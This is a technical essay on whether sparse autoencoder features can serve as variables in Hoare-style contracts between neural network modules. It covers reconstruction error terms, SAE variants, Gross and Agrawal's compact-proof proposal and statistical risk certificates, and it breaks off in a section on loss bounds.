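# Sparse autoencoder features as variables in contracts between neural network modules

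## Module contracts and sparse autoencoder features

In software engineering, a contract is a pair of conditions on one part of a program: a precondition on its input, and a postcondition that its output satisfies whenever the precondition held. Contracts let an engineer reason about a large program one part at a time. Neural networks also consist of parts that run one after another, so anyone who wants to prove something about a large network has the same reason to work piecewise. Conditions are harder to write for a neural network because it has no named variables for them to refer to. Its parts pass each other long lists of numbers, and nobody knows what most of those numbers stand for.

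A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a list of another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The directions in the dictionary are called features, and many of them track things a person can label, such as a particular word, a grammatical structure or a topic. Features might therefore serve as the variables in contracts for parts of a network. It is unsettled whether they can, and the answer depends largely on which properties a variable needs for use in a proof.

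A module is any part of a network that can be treated as a single function, such as a layer or a block of layers. An interface is the place where one module passes its activation vector to the next. The activation vector, written h, is the list of numbers the network computes there for one token (a word or a piece of one). In a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, the usual interface is the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output.

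### Conditions that chain

Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, put a program between two conditions. The formula P{A}Q means that if P is true before program A starts, Q is true when A finishes. His worked example divides x by y, both non-negative whole numbers, by subtracting y again and again:

```
r := x; q := 0;
while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := 1 + q)
```

With x = 17 and y = 5, the remainder r goes 17, 12, 7, 2 while the quotient q goes 0, 1, 2, 3, and the loop stops because 2 is smaller than 5. The contract has no precondition, and its postcondition is that r is smaller than y and that x = r + y·q. The contract doesn't depend on the method, so a program that did long division could also satisfy it.

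To prove it, Hoare cuts the program after the first line. Call that line A and the loop B. When A finishes, x = r + y·q is true for a trivial reason, since r equals x and q is zero. Each pass through the loop takes y away from r and adds one to q, which leaves r + y·q where it was, so the equation is still true when B stops. And B stops only when y ≤ r is false. The step that glues the two halves together is the rule of composition:

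$$\text{if } P\{A\}Q \ \text{ and } \ Q\{B\}R, \ \text{ then } \ P\{A;B\}R.$$

If A guarantees Q under P, and B guarantees R under Q, the chain guarantees R under P. A's guarantee only has to imply B's assumption, not match it word for word, because Hoare's rule of consequence allows weakening a postcondition or strengthening a precondition.

Hoare noted that P{A}Q covers only runs that finish. If y = 0, the division loop above never ends, but its contract is still formally true. This is much less of a problem for neural networks, because one pass through the layers takes a fixed number of steps.

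Two of his arguments for the method apply directly to neural networks. The proof of a subroutine becomes a lemma in the proof of any program that calls it, so the subroutine needs only one proof. One may also replace the subroutine with any other that satisfies the same contract. A developer who retrains one block of a network would therefore have to recheck only that block, not the rest of the proof.

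All of this depends on Q, the condition in the middle. In the division program, Q is x = r + y·q, which is short because it can use the variables r and q. One could in principle state Q as a condition on the long string of bits in the computer's memory at that point, but no one would find it that way or recognise it afterwards.

### Contracts at the edge of a network

People already prove contracts about neural networks. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle*, proved that a car steered by a network of over 20,000 nodes never leaves a road 6 units wide, provided that the wind shifts by at most 1 per time step and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25. Their proof needs one contract on the network. If the current sensor reading x and the previous reading y both lie between −3.25 and 3.25, the network's output must differ from y − 2x by less than 1.25. A neural network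 verifier called Marabou checks this, and the proof assistant Agda then uses it as a lemma in an induction over time steps. (They admit that a network of this size is overkill for so easy a task.)

In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) cite Hoare and use the same form for networks that choose video bit rates or control congestion on a computer network. Their preconditions are an interval for each input, and their postconditions are a set of allowed outputs. Such conditions are usually written in linear real arithmetic, as in *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026). Formulas in this logic join linear expressions over real-valued variables with connectives such as "and" and "implies". The logic is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a formula in it is true.

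In both applications the variables are inputs and outputs of the network that already have meanings, such as a sensor reading or the size of a video buffer. Daggitt and colleagues deliberately treat the network as one closed box, and remark that traditional verification is hard to apply partly because the network is hard to split into parts with identifiable sub-tasks. To use the composition rule inside the network, someone has to write a Q at an interface where no engineer has named the variables.

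### Why neurons make poor variables

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022), Olah compares understanding a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program, where the network's parameters are like binary code and its activations are like memory. A line such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y are, and a reverse engineer looking at raw memory must first work out where one variable stops and the next begins. Olah thinks having coherent variables matters more than modularity, because a program written as one giant function might be hard to follow, but a program whose memory does not divide into such variables would be far harder.

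The obvious candidates for the variables are neurons, the individual entries of the activation vector at a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each entry. Some neurons correspond to one recognisable thing, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. Suppose a middle condition reads "neuron 12 is at least 2", and neuron 12 is the one in the language model. The downstream module must then meet its guarantee on both Korean text and HTTP requests, because both can satisfy the condition. Few useful guarantees would hold for such different inputs.

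The usual explanation is superposition: the network stores more directions than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in networks small enough to inspect. They generated synthetic data with, say, five properties of differing importance, and trained a network to squeeze the five into two numbers and then recover them, by

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b),$$

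where ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With properties that were always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. As the properties became sparser (each of them absent from most examples), networks of this kind began to store more properties than they had dimensions. At first they did it in pairs that point in exactly opposite directions, and then in more elaborate arrangements.

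When a layer represents more properties than it has neurons, their directions cannot all be at right angles, and some neurons must take part in several directions. Directions that are not at right angles interfere, so when one property is present, several others look slightly present. If properties are rare, two overlapping ones seldom occur together, and a ReLU with a negative bias removes the small amounts that leak through. High-dimensional spaces also limit interference because they have room for many directions that are almost at right angles.

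The superposition hypothesis is less certain to hold in real language models than its popularity suggests. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks, and *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) still describes superposition as a hypothesised mechanism. A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition, as the title of the essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* warns. Bricken and colleagues calculate the loss for a network with a single on/off neuron and four properties A, B, C and D that never occur together, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the network predicts A perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾·ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training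 therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

Whatever the cause, a contract writer cannot read one specific meaning from a neuron's value. The problem is worse at the interfaces where one would most like to divide a network into modules. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying an invertible linear map to a word embedding and undoing it in the weights that follow gives an identical model with completely different coordinates. Roughly the same argument applies to the residual stream, since layers also read from and write to it through linear maps, so there is no particular reason to treat its individual entries as meaningful units.

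### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation vector is a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set, finding those directions means recovering a long vector of coefficients from the much shorter activation vector. This is possible only because most of the coefficients are zero. The exact problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Bricken and colleagues chose a sparse autoencoder partly because it scales to billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might recover directions that the network itself cannot read. This matters for contracts because a condition on something the next module cannot read does not help prove what that module does.

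An SAE has an encoder, an activation function and a decoder. For an activation vector h with d entries,

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The vector z, called the code, has m entries, where the dictionary size m is much larger than d. Entry zᵢ is the activation of feature i, and column i of W_dec is that feature's direction, so the reconstruction ĥ is a fixed offset plus the sum of each direction multiplied by its activation. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 16 million features on GPT-4 activations.

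Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small on average over a large set of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}(h) = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + S(z).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards sparse codes. The main variants differ in the activation function σ and the penalty S.

The original version takes σ to be ReLU and S to be λ‖z‖₁, a constant times the sum of the activations. The directions must keep a fixed length during training, because otherwise the weights could reduce the sum by making the activations smaller and the directions longer. The penalty also pulls every activation towards zero, including those of features that ought to be on, so the SAE systematically underestimates them. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute this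 shrinkage to using one set of weights both to decide which features are on and to estimate how strongly. Their gated variant applies the penalty only to the first task. Shrinkage matters for a contract that compares a feature's activation with 3, since the same activation vector could score 3.2 in one SAE and 2.6 in another that shrinks more.

Gao and colleagues drop the penalty. Their TopK function fixes the number of active features by keeping the k largest entries and setting the rest to zero. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) uses JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold θᵢ, leaves entries above it unchanged, and sets the rest to zero. Its penalty is λ‖z‖₀, a constant times the number of active features. This count has no useful gradient, so the method uses an approximate one computed from entries in a narrow band around the threshold.

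A made-up example shows the differences. Take four encoder outputs before σ: 0.4, 3.1, 1.2 and −0.7. ReLU gives 0.4, 3.1, 1.2, 0. TopK with k = 2 gives 0, 3.1, 1.2, 0, and JumpReLU with every threshold at 1 gives the same. If the fourth output rises from −0.7 to 1.5 and the others stay the same, the third feature keeps its value of 1.2 under JumpReLU but drops to zero under TopK, because the fourth feature has replaced it in the top two. So a TopK condition on one feature is implicitly a condition on all of them, which is awkward in a contract. One solution is to train with TopK and switch functions afterwards. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) does this with an SAE for GPT-4o, replacing TopK with JumpReLU so that each feature's value is independent of the rest. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does something similar with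 BatchTopK, which keeps the largest entries across a whole batch of activation vectors during training and uses a fixed threshold afterwards.

A JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 1 never takes a value between 0 and 1, so requiring it to be at most 0.5 is the same as requiring it to be off. An arbitrarily small change in h can also move the feature from 0 to just over 1.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

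Whatever the variant, one equation holds exactly:

$$h = \hat h + e, \qquad e := h - \hat h.$$

The vector e is the reconstruction residual. The equation is true by definition and would be true of a useless SAE, so everything depends on how large e is and what is in it. Two averages summarise the quality of an SAE. One is L₀, the mean number of active features per activation vector. The other is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, use to study what SAEs miss. In its simplest form it is

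$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathbb{E}[h]\rVert_2^2}.$$

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides a sparse autoencoder's squared reconstruction error by the squared error of always predicting the average activation vector. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than that constant guess. Because FVU is an average over inputs, it doesn't limit the error on any particular input.

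It also does not measure how much the missing part matters to the network. Gao and colleagues tested that by running GPT-4 with their largest SAE's reconstructions in place of the true activations. On a scale where setting the activations to zero scores 0% and using the true activations scores 100%, the SAE scored 98.2%. This scale is lenient because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They preferred to compare the patched GPT-4 with models trained using less compute, and found that it predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

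A transcoder is a sparse dictionary model that learns to reproduce a layer's output from that layer's input, whereas an SAE reproduces a vector from itself. Transcoders matter for contracts because their sparse codes describe what a module does between two interfaces, and their error is the difference between the module's output and that of a simplified copy.

A crosscoder reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared code. Each feature has a single activation and a separate direction for every layer, so one variable can span several interfaces.

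### A contract in feature language

Suppose modules A and B meet at an interface where someone has trained an SAE, and B runs from there to the end of the network. Define the answer margin as the score the network gives the correct answer minus the highest score it gives any other. A contract for B might then read: if feature 1 is at least 3 and feature 2 is at most 0.5, the answer margin is positive. In symbols, for every h,

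$$z_1(h) \ge 3 \ \text{ and } \ z_2(h) \le 0.5 \ \implies \ \text{margin}(B(h)) > 0.$$

The labels make the contract readable. Feature 1 might be labeled "the question asks for a capital city" and feature 2 "the sentence contains a negation". For A, one would prove that every prompt of a certain kind leads to an h with z₁ ≥ 3 and z₂ ≤ 0.5. The rule of composition would then combine this result with the next module's contract to give a guarantee for the two modules together.

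This form is convenient because, with ReLU or JumpReLU, each condition on a feature is a single linear inequality on h, which existing verifiers already accept. But two inequalities barely constrain a vector with thousands of entries. Read literally, the contract requires B to produce a positive margin even on vectors that no text would give rise to, so a proof would almost certainly need further clauses to limit the other features and the reconstruction residual.

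Such a contract is sound if the margin is positive for every activation vector that meets the precondition, whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. To chain two contracts, module A must guarantee the inequalities that module B assumes. Each module also adds slack, and in a network with dozens of layers the total must stay small enough for the final guarantee to be useful.

The third question is whether the contract's labels accurately describe its features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use "feature" for any learned direction, interpretable or not. A person or another model adds the label afterwards, usually from the examples on which the feature is most active. Gao and colleagues describe a unit from earlier work that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", although an explanation covering every "stop" still scored highly. Labels can also be wrong because a larger dictionary may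 split one feature into several narrower ones, or because a general feature may fail to fire where a more specific one fires instead. If feature 2 fails to fire on some sentences that contain a negation, z₂ ≤ 0.5 does not guarantee that a sentence has no negation, and the contract above can be formally proved and still mislead readers.

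## The case for contracts over features with an explicit error term

A contract can be sound even if the SAE behind it is inaccurate. The equation h = ĥ + e holds for every SAE, so a proof can use features for the part of h that they describe and treat the reconstruction residual e as an unknown vector of limited size. Engineers treat measurement error in much the same way. In the steering proof of Daggitt and colleagues, the network's contract covers readings slightly beyond each edge of the road to allow for a limited sensor error. The proof requires the network to steer well on every reading that such an error could produce, whatever its cause.

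### One interface

Suppose module A hands its activation vector to module B at an interface with a trained SAE. Let C be a set of allowed codes, such as all codes with z₁ ≥ 3, and let ε be the error bound. The middle condition is then

$$Q(h):\quad h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} + e, \qquad z \in C, \qquad \lVert e\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

A must guarantee Q for every input that meets its own precondition. B must reach its postcondition R from every vector of this form:

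$$\text{for all } z \in C \text{ and all } e \text{ with } \lVert e\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon:\quad R\big(B(W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} + e)\big).$$

Hoare's rule of composition then lets us combine the two contracts, because B's contract covers the vector that A actually produces. This argument doesn't rely on the feature labels, the superposition hypothesis, or the SAE being good. With a bad SAE, we can only prove a large ε for A, and B's contract becomes hard or impossible to prove. But a bad SAE can't make a false guarantee provable, which is the main attraction of the approach.

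Here is a small example. Let B's answer margin be a dot product, w·h, where w has length 2. The SAE has no offset, and its first two features have directions d₁ and d₂ of length 1, with w·d₁ = 1 and w·d₂ = −1. Feature 1 therefore raises the margin and feature 2 lowers it. Module A guarantees that z₁ is at least 3, that z₂ is between 0 and 0.5, that all other features are zero, and that e is no longer than ε. Then

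$$w\cdot h = z_1 - z_2 + w\cdot e \;\ge\; 3 - 0.5 - 2\varepsilon = 2.5 - 2\varepsilon.$$

The term 2ε appears because a dot product can't be less than minus the product of the two vectors' lengths. With ε = 0.4, the margin is at least 1.7, so the contract holds. With ε = 1.5, the lower bound on the margin is −0.5, which doesn't rule out a negative margin, and so a wrong answer. Any error bound below 1.25 guarantees a positive margin.

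For example, take w = (1, 1, 1, 1), d₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0) and d₂ = (0, −1, 0, 0). The least favourable reconstruction that A's guarantee allows is (3, −0.5, 0, 0), with a margin of 2.5. The most harmful residual e of length 0.4 is (−0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2), and adding it gives (2.8, −0.7, −0.2, −0.2), with a margin of 1.7. Improving this bound therefore requires more information about e. The network may never produce a residual that points exactly against w, but the contract has to cover that case.

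Naming a feature in the contract can give a stronger guarantee than leaving it in the error term. Suppose a third feature may also be active, with z₃ up to 2 and w·d₃ = −0.3. If the contract names it, it lowers the margin by at most 0.6, and the margin at ε = 0.4 is still at least 1.1. If the contract leaves it in the residual, e can be up to 2 units longer, so ε rises to 2.4 and the guaranteed margin drops to −2.3. This is because the proof can use the known direction of a named feature but must allow for the worst direction for everything in e. A good dictionary helps a proof by moving as much of h as possible out of e.

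### Ways to carry the residual

The most exact option is to compute e for one input and write it down. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) to trace how a language model arrives at a particular answer. They trained a cross-layer transcoder on the model's multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When they replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of a set of test prompts that excluded easy cases.

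To match the original model more closely on one prompt, they freeze the attention patterns (which set how much each token draws on the others) and the normalisation factors at their recorded values. They then add back, at every token and layer, what the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The corrected model reproduces the original's activations and outputs on that prompt exactly. The added corrections appear as error nodes in their graphs of the computation. Sparse feature circuits, an earlier method built on SAEs, also uses error nodes.

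An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a graph can show how much an error contributed to the answer but not what produced the error. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, follows the same design and treats error nodes as sources of influence alongside features and input tokens. In one example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, the completeness score was 0.80. This score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features rather than error nodes.

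A recorded residual gives an exact margin. If z₁ = 3.4, z₂ = 0.2 and w·e = −0.3 on some prompt, the margin in the example above is exactly 2.9, while the bound for ε = 0.4 gives only 2.4. But e differs from prompt to prompt. A theorem about a thousand prompts needs a thousand recorded vectors, and recording each one means running the model on that prompt, which gives the answer without a proof. It also isn't safe to reuse a recorded residual on a slightly altered prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare their corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. When they perturbed the corrected model and the original in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies compounded over further layers.

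A norm ball keeps only the error bound ε, so it covers infinitely many inputs at once but loses the error's direction. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example with two activation vectors, (a, 0) and (0, a). One reconstruction returns (a + δ, 0) and (0, a), while another returns (a, 0) and (0, a + δ). Both have squared error δ² and use one active feature per vector, but the first distorts linear readouts of the first coordinate and the second distorts readouts of the second. A contract with a norm ball has to allow for both. The paper also shows that limiting the size of the error limits the distortion of regularised linear readouts, so the ball is safe, though often more conservative than necessary.

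A box limits each entry of e separately. Its conditions are linear inequalities, which verifiers such as Marabou accept directly, while the Euclidean ball's condition is quadratic. But the smallest box around a ball of radius 0.4 also allows longer residuals near its corners. One corner is (−0.4, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4), which has length 0.8 and lowers the guaranteed margin in the example from 1.7 to 0.9. In a residual stream with 4,096 entries, the corners of such a box are 64 times as far from the center as the ball's surface. A box gives a better bound if someone can prove a tight range for each entry instead of deriving all the ranges from one ε.

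*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) describes verifiers that represent sets of vectors as boxes, polytopes or zonotopes and push each whole set through a network. A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by a coefficient from a limited range. Feature contracts suit this shape well because the dictionary directions can serve as the fixed directions and the allowed activations as the coefficient ranges. A box for e adds one direction per entry. The contract would need an upper limit on z₁ as well as the lower one, because a zonotope is bounded.

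A contract could instead limit e only in the directions that B reads. In the example, B needs only a lower limit on w·e, so even a huge residual orthogonal to w would do no harm. This is by far the tightest condition, but it puts B's weights into A's guarantee. A developer who retrains B would then have to prove A's side again, which contracts are largely meant to avoid. A bound on the norm of e wastes some of the margin but keeps the two modules independent.

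### Where the code comes from

The condition Q uses a code z but does not specify how to find it. Either the encoder defines z, or the contract only requires that some suitable z exists. The choice affects what the provers have to do and what a reader can conclude from a feature's label.

#### The encoder defines the code

If z is defined as the encoder's output, the encoder's weights become part of the formula. Xie and colleagues call a network that appears inside a contract a specification network. Their motivating example is a self-driving car that must slow down when a stop sign appears. Nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels, so they propose training a second network, g, to detect stop signs, and then proving that whenever g outputs "yes", the driving network outputs "decelerate". They write such contracts in a notation that follows Hoare's. To check one, they turn each neuron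 of both networks into an equation and give the formula to a solver. With ReLU neurons, the formula stays within linear real arithmetic.

One of the properties Xie and colleagues tested is close to a feature contract with an error term. It uses an autoencoder as the specification network and requires the classifier's confidence to exceed some threshold whenever the autoencoder reconstructs an image to within ε and the classifier assigns that image to class c. The reconstruction clause is meant to exclude images unlike the training data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the counterexamples found with the clause looked like digits, whereas those found without it were often random noise and none that they found looked close to the dataset. A limit on e in a feature contract similarly rules out many of the activation vectors that no text would produce.

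Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 verification tasks with a limit of 30 minutes each, and only one timed out. But the autoencoders had a single hidden layer of 10 neurons, and the images for that property were at most 16 by 16 pixels. Most tasks ended in a counterexample, which is unsurprising because nobody had trained the networks to satisfy the properties. The largest SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained had 131,072 features. An SAE of that size would add over a thousand times as many neurons to the formula as any of these specification networks had.

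Software support is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. Daggitt and colleagues noted that Marabou's query language couldn't express a condition on two networks at once, such as requiring a small "student" network to stay within ε of the "teacher" it imitates. They attributed this to the language, not the solver, and Xie and colleagues extended Marabou to several networks without substantial changes to its core. The error clause for a transcoder has the same form as the student–teacher condition, since a transcoder imitates a layer.

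The formula is also easier to check if the contract fixes which features are on. With a JumpReLU encoder, "feature 7 is off" is one linear inequality on h, and the activation of a feature that is on is an affine function of h. The residual is then affine in h too, so the encoder adds many inequalities but no case splits for the solver. Each feature that the contract leaves free to be on or off adds a case split.

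The more serious problem is that TopK and JumpReLU encoders are discontinuous, so the residual can jump too. When a tiny change in h switches off a feature with a threshold of 1 and a direction of length 1, the reconstruction moves by about 1. A residual of length 0.4 can then grow to about 1.4, which exceeds the example's limit of 1.25. This matters because A's proof will usually involve approximations, and showing that h is very close to a vector with a known code doesn't show that h has nearly the same code.

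A contract can avoid the jump by keeping the encoder output away from the threshold. If the encoder weights for the feature have length 1 and the proof pins down h to within 0.2, then the feature is certainly off when the encoder output is at most 0.8 and certainly on when it is above 1.2. The contract makes no guarantee for inputs in between. The requirement z₁ ≥ 3 is barely affected, since 3 is far from the threshold. The requirement z₂ ≤ 0.5 is harder to prove, because A's proof has to keep feature 2's encoder output at 0.8 or below to guarantee that the feature is off. For TopK, the contract needs a gap between the k-th largest encoder output and the next one. Plain ReLU encoders don't have this problem, because their activations change continuously with h.

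#### Some code exists

The alternative is to leave out the encoder and require only that some code in C reconstructs h to within ε:

$$\text{there is a } z \in C \text{ with } \lVert h - W_{\text{dec}}\,z - b_{\text{dec}}\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

With an explicit error term, a small change in h never forces a jump in z or ε. If h moves by 0.1, the same z still works once ε is 0.1 larger. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses an explicit error term in its proof about a small language model. In practice the encoder supplies a code for each input, but the proof treats the code as a given vector and checks only its distance from the input, because that check takes little compute and recording the encoder's computation would take a lot.

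A contract of this kind can also use better codes than the encoder finds. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze the decoders of trained SAEs and searched for codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks dictionary directions one at a time. The search reduced reconstruction error by 15 to 25% relative to the trained encoder in every setting tested. Those are averages over held-out activations, so they don't establish a smaller ε for all inputs. If the same reduction held in the worst case, an error bound of 1.5 in the example would fall to between 1.275 and 1.125. With a 15% reduction the contract would still narrowly fail, and with a 25% reduction it would guarantee a margin of 0.25.

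Every vector that satisfies the encoder's version of Q also satisfies this one, but the reverse isn't true. A's guarantee is therefore easier to prove, but B's is harder because it must hold for more vectors.

The code also stops being unique. Suppose d₁ and d₂ are at right angles and the dictionary contains a third direction halfway between them, d₃ = (d₁ + d₂)/√2. Then 3d₁ + 3d₂ equals 3√2·d₃, so the same vector has one exact code with features 1 and 2 both at 3, and another with both at zero and feature 3 at 3√2. We can therefore prove both that some code for this vector has feature 2 on and that some code has it off. Requiring a sparse code would favour the one that uses d₃, but sparsity doesn't always pick out a single code, particularly when ε allows some error.

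The error term alone makes a condition's meaning less precise. Suppose h = 3d₁ + 0.9d₂, ε = 0.4, and the contract requires z₂ ≤ 0.5. The code z₁ = 3, z₂ = 0.5 satisfies the contract, because the remaining 0.4·d₂ fits inside the error term. The theorem about the margin still holds, since the actual margin is 2.1 and the guarantee is 1.7. But if feature 2 is labeled "the sentence contains a negation", a reader of the contract would think the amount of negation in h was at most 0.5, when it was in effect 0.9. The existential version is therefore better for proving things about outputs, and the encoder's version is better for telling people which features were active.

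A compromise is to use the encoder to propose a code and then check that code in the proof. This works well for a finite list of inputs. But for a contract about all inputs of some kind, A's prover needs a rule that gives a code for each possible h, and the obvious rule is the encoder, which has jumps.

### Gross and Agrawal's proposal

In 2025 Jason Gross, who works on software verification and interpretability, and Rajashree Agrawal proposed a way to build such proofs almost automatically. They work on compact proofs, which prove a bound on a model's performance and are shorter than running the model on every input. Gross explained the idea to Filan in the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. Running every possible input through a small transformer that outputs the largest of four numbers takes a minute or so, but for the largest of twenty it would take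 about as long as training GPT-4. Someone who understands how the network works should be able to prove nearly the same accuracy with much less computation, so Gross and Agrawal treat the length of the proof and the tightness of its bound as a measure of understanding.

The proof starts from a crosscoder and has two parts. In the first, which concerns only the crosscoder, the prover encodes every data point, stores the codes in the proof, decodes each one at the last layer, and computes the loss that would result if the crosscoder described the model perfectly. In the second, the prover bounds the crosscoder's error. At the first layer, the prover measures how far each decoded code is from the model's real activation vector, which puts the real vector inside a ball of radius ε around the decoded one. The prover then has to work out how much an error of up to ε can change the output.

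Gross and Agrawal say that the proof is valid for any codes. Encoding a data point wrongly only loosens the bound, so the computation needed to train the crosscoder and run its encoder doesn't count towards the length of the proof. They conclude that the meaning of a feature lies in the decoder, and that the encoder affects only how good the features are. In the terms used above, they use an existential code with a norm ball.

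Following each ball through the network separately would not reduce the work, because there are as many balls as data points. Reducing it requires an extra assumption about features, called the linear interaction assumption, that the network's nonlinear steps act on a sum of features roughly as they would act on each feature separately. The proof could then push each feature through the network once and add up the results. The assumption won't hold exactly, so the proof has to bound the violations. Gross suggests doing this by looking at pairs of features. At each point in the network, the proof would take the feature with the strongest effect and count every other active feature's contribution as an error. The work grows with the square of the number of features times the computation needed to run the model once, which is still independent of the number of data points. Where three or four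 features matter together, a longer proof can treat them together.

The assumption that features don't interact is separate from the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a network stores features as directions that add up. If that hypothesis fails, the reconstruction error will be large, but features can interact even when the reconstruction is perfect. Gross and Agrawal use the prompt "The first letter of January is" as an example. Before the relevant attention step, the activation vector at "is" contains no information about the letter J, because that information is at the position of "January". A crosscoder can represent the presence of J at "is" after the step without capturing the interaction that put it there.

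They apply the same distinction to what they call error features, the crosscoder counterpart of error nodes. Adding error features makes the description match the original model exactly, but a proof needs far more computation to account for an error feature than for an ordinary one. In their view, this corresponds formally to the fact that error features may be extremely hard to interpret. Large error features at one computational budget suggest that the model's representations have no simple linear decomposition at that level of detail, and large ones across a wide range of budgets would be evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. If the error features are small but the proved bounds on them are loose, it is more likely that features interact in ways the crosscoder misses.

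Gross and Agrawal prefer crosscoders to SAEs because a separate SAE at each interface gives a layer different input and output codes, and the prover needs a rule that connects them. They say that their method doesn't work for SAEs without a good account of these connections, which interpretability researchers call circuits. A crosscoder has one code for all layers, so a layer's contract is that an input close to the decoded code leads to an output close to the decoded code. They also expect crosscoders to be cleaner than SAEs at picking out the features that the model really uses.

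However, the shared code makes it harder to write modular contracts. The crosscoder in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* computes each code from the activations of all the layers, including those after the interface. If the encoder defined the code, module A's guarantee would depend on activations that module B hasn't computed yet, and retraining B would change the meaning of A's postcondition. Requiring only that a suitable code exists removes the circularity from the proof, but the search for a good code still uses the whole network. Two teams who each maintain one module would probably be better off with an SAE at the interface, even though someone would then have to supply the missing circuits.

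*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, of which Gross is a corresponding author, worked out the proposal for a small model trained on children's stories. Its bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but too loose to give any information about the whole model.

Gross himself told Filan that the biggest problem for proofs is noise, meaning many small numbers that roughly cancel on average but that a worst-case proof has to add up as if they never did. In the earlier example, where the residual stream has 4,096 entries, a residual of length 0.4 that points in a random direction typically changes the margin by about 0.0125, but the contract has to allow for 0.8. Gross was advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress such noise, and he said he had found no fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up. Fine-tuning can't remove all of it, because some of what looks like noise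 at one point in the network is useful at another.

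## The case for a statistical guarantee instead of a worst-case one

A worst-case contract must allow for the most harmful reconstruction residual of a given length, even if no text ever produces it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) calls this a "pessimal ablation", in which a proof assumes the most harmful values for any part of the network it doesn't explain. The paper studied one-layer transformers that output the largest of four numbers, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. Deleting a component that looked unimportant left the accuracy at 99.93%. But several of the shorter proofs, which used pessimal ablation for everything they left unexplained, guaranteed an accuracy of only 61 to 70%.

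A developer who cares about ordinary prompts might bound the error on average, or on all but a small share of prompts, instead of in the worst case. In the earlier example, the answer margin was at least 2.5 − 2ε. Suppose the reconstruction residual is shorter than 0.4 on 99.9% of prompts but reaches 1.5 on a few. A worst-case contract has to use ε = 1.5, which doesn't guarantee a positive margin. A statistical contract can use ε = 0.4 and guarantee a margin of at least 1.7 on 99.9% of prompts.

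### A risk certificate that passes through the SAE

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, prove a guarantee of this kind for real language models. They replace a model M's activation vector at a chosen layer with its SAE reconstruction, keeping the 64 largest features, and run the remaining layers as usual. They then use the loss of this proxy model to bound M's loss.

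The loss is the average number of bits per token needed to encode the text under the model's predictions. It could be infinite if the model gave the actual next token a probability of zero, so the predictions are mixed half and half with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. All losses then lie in an interval of width Δ, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B.

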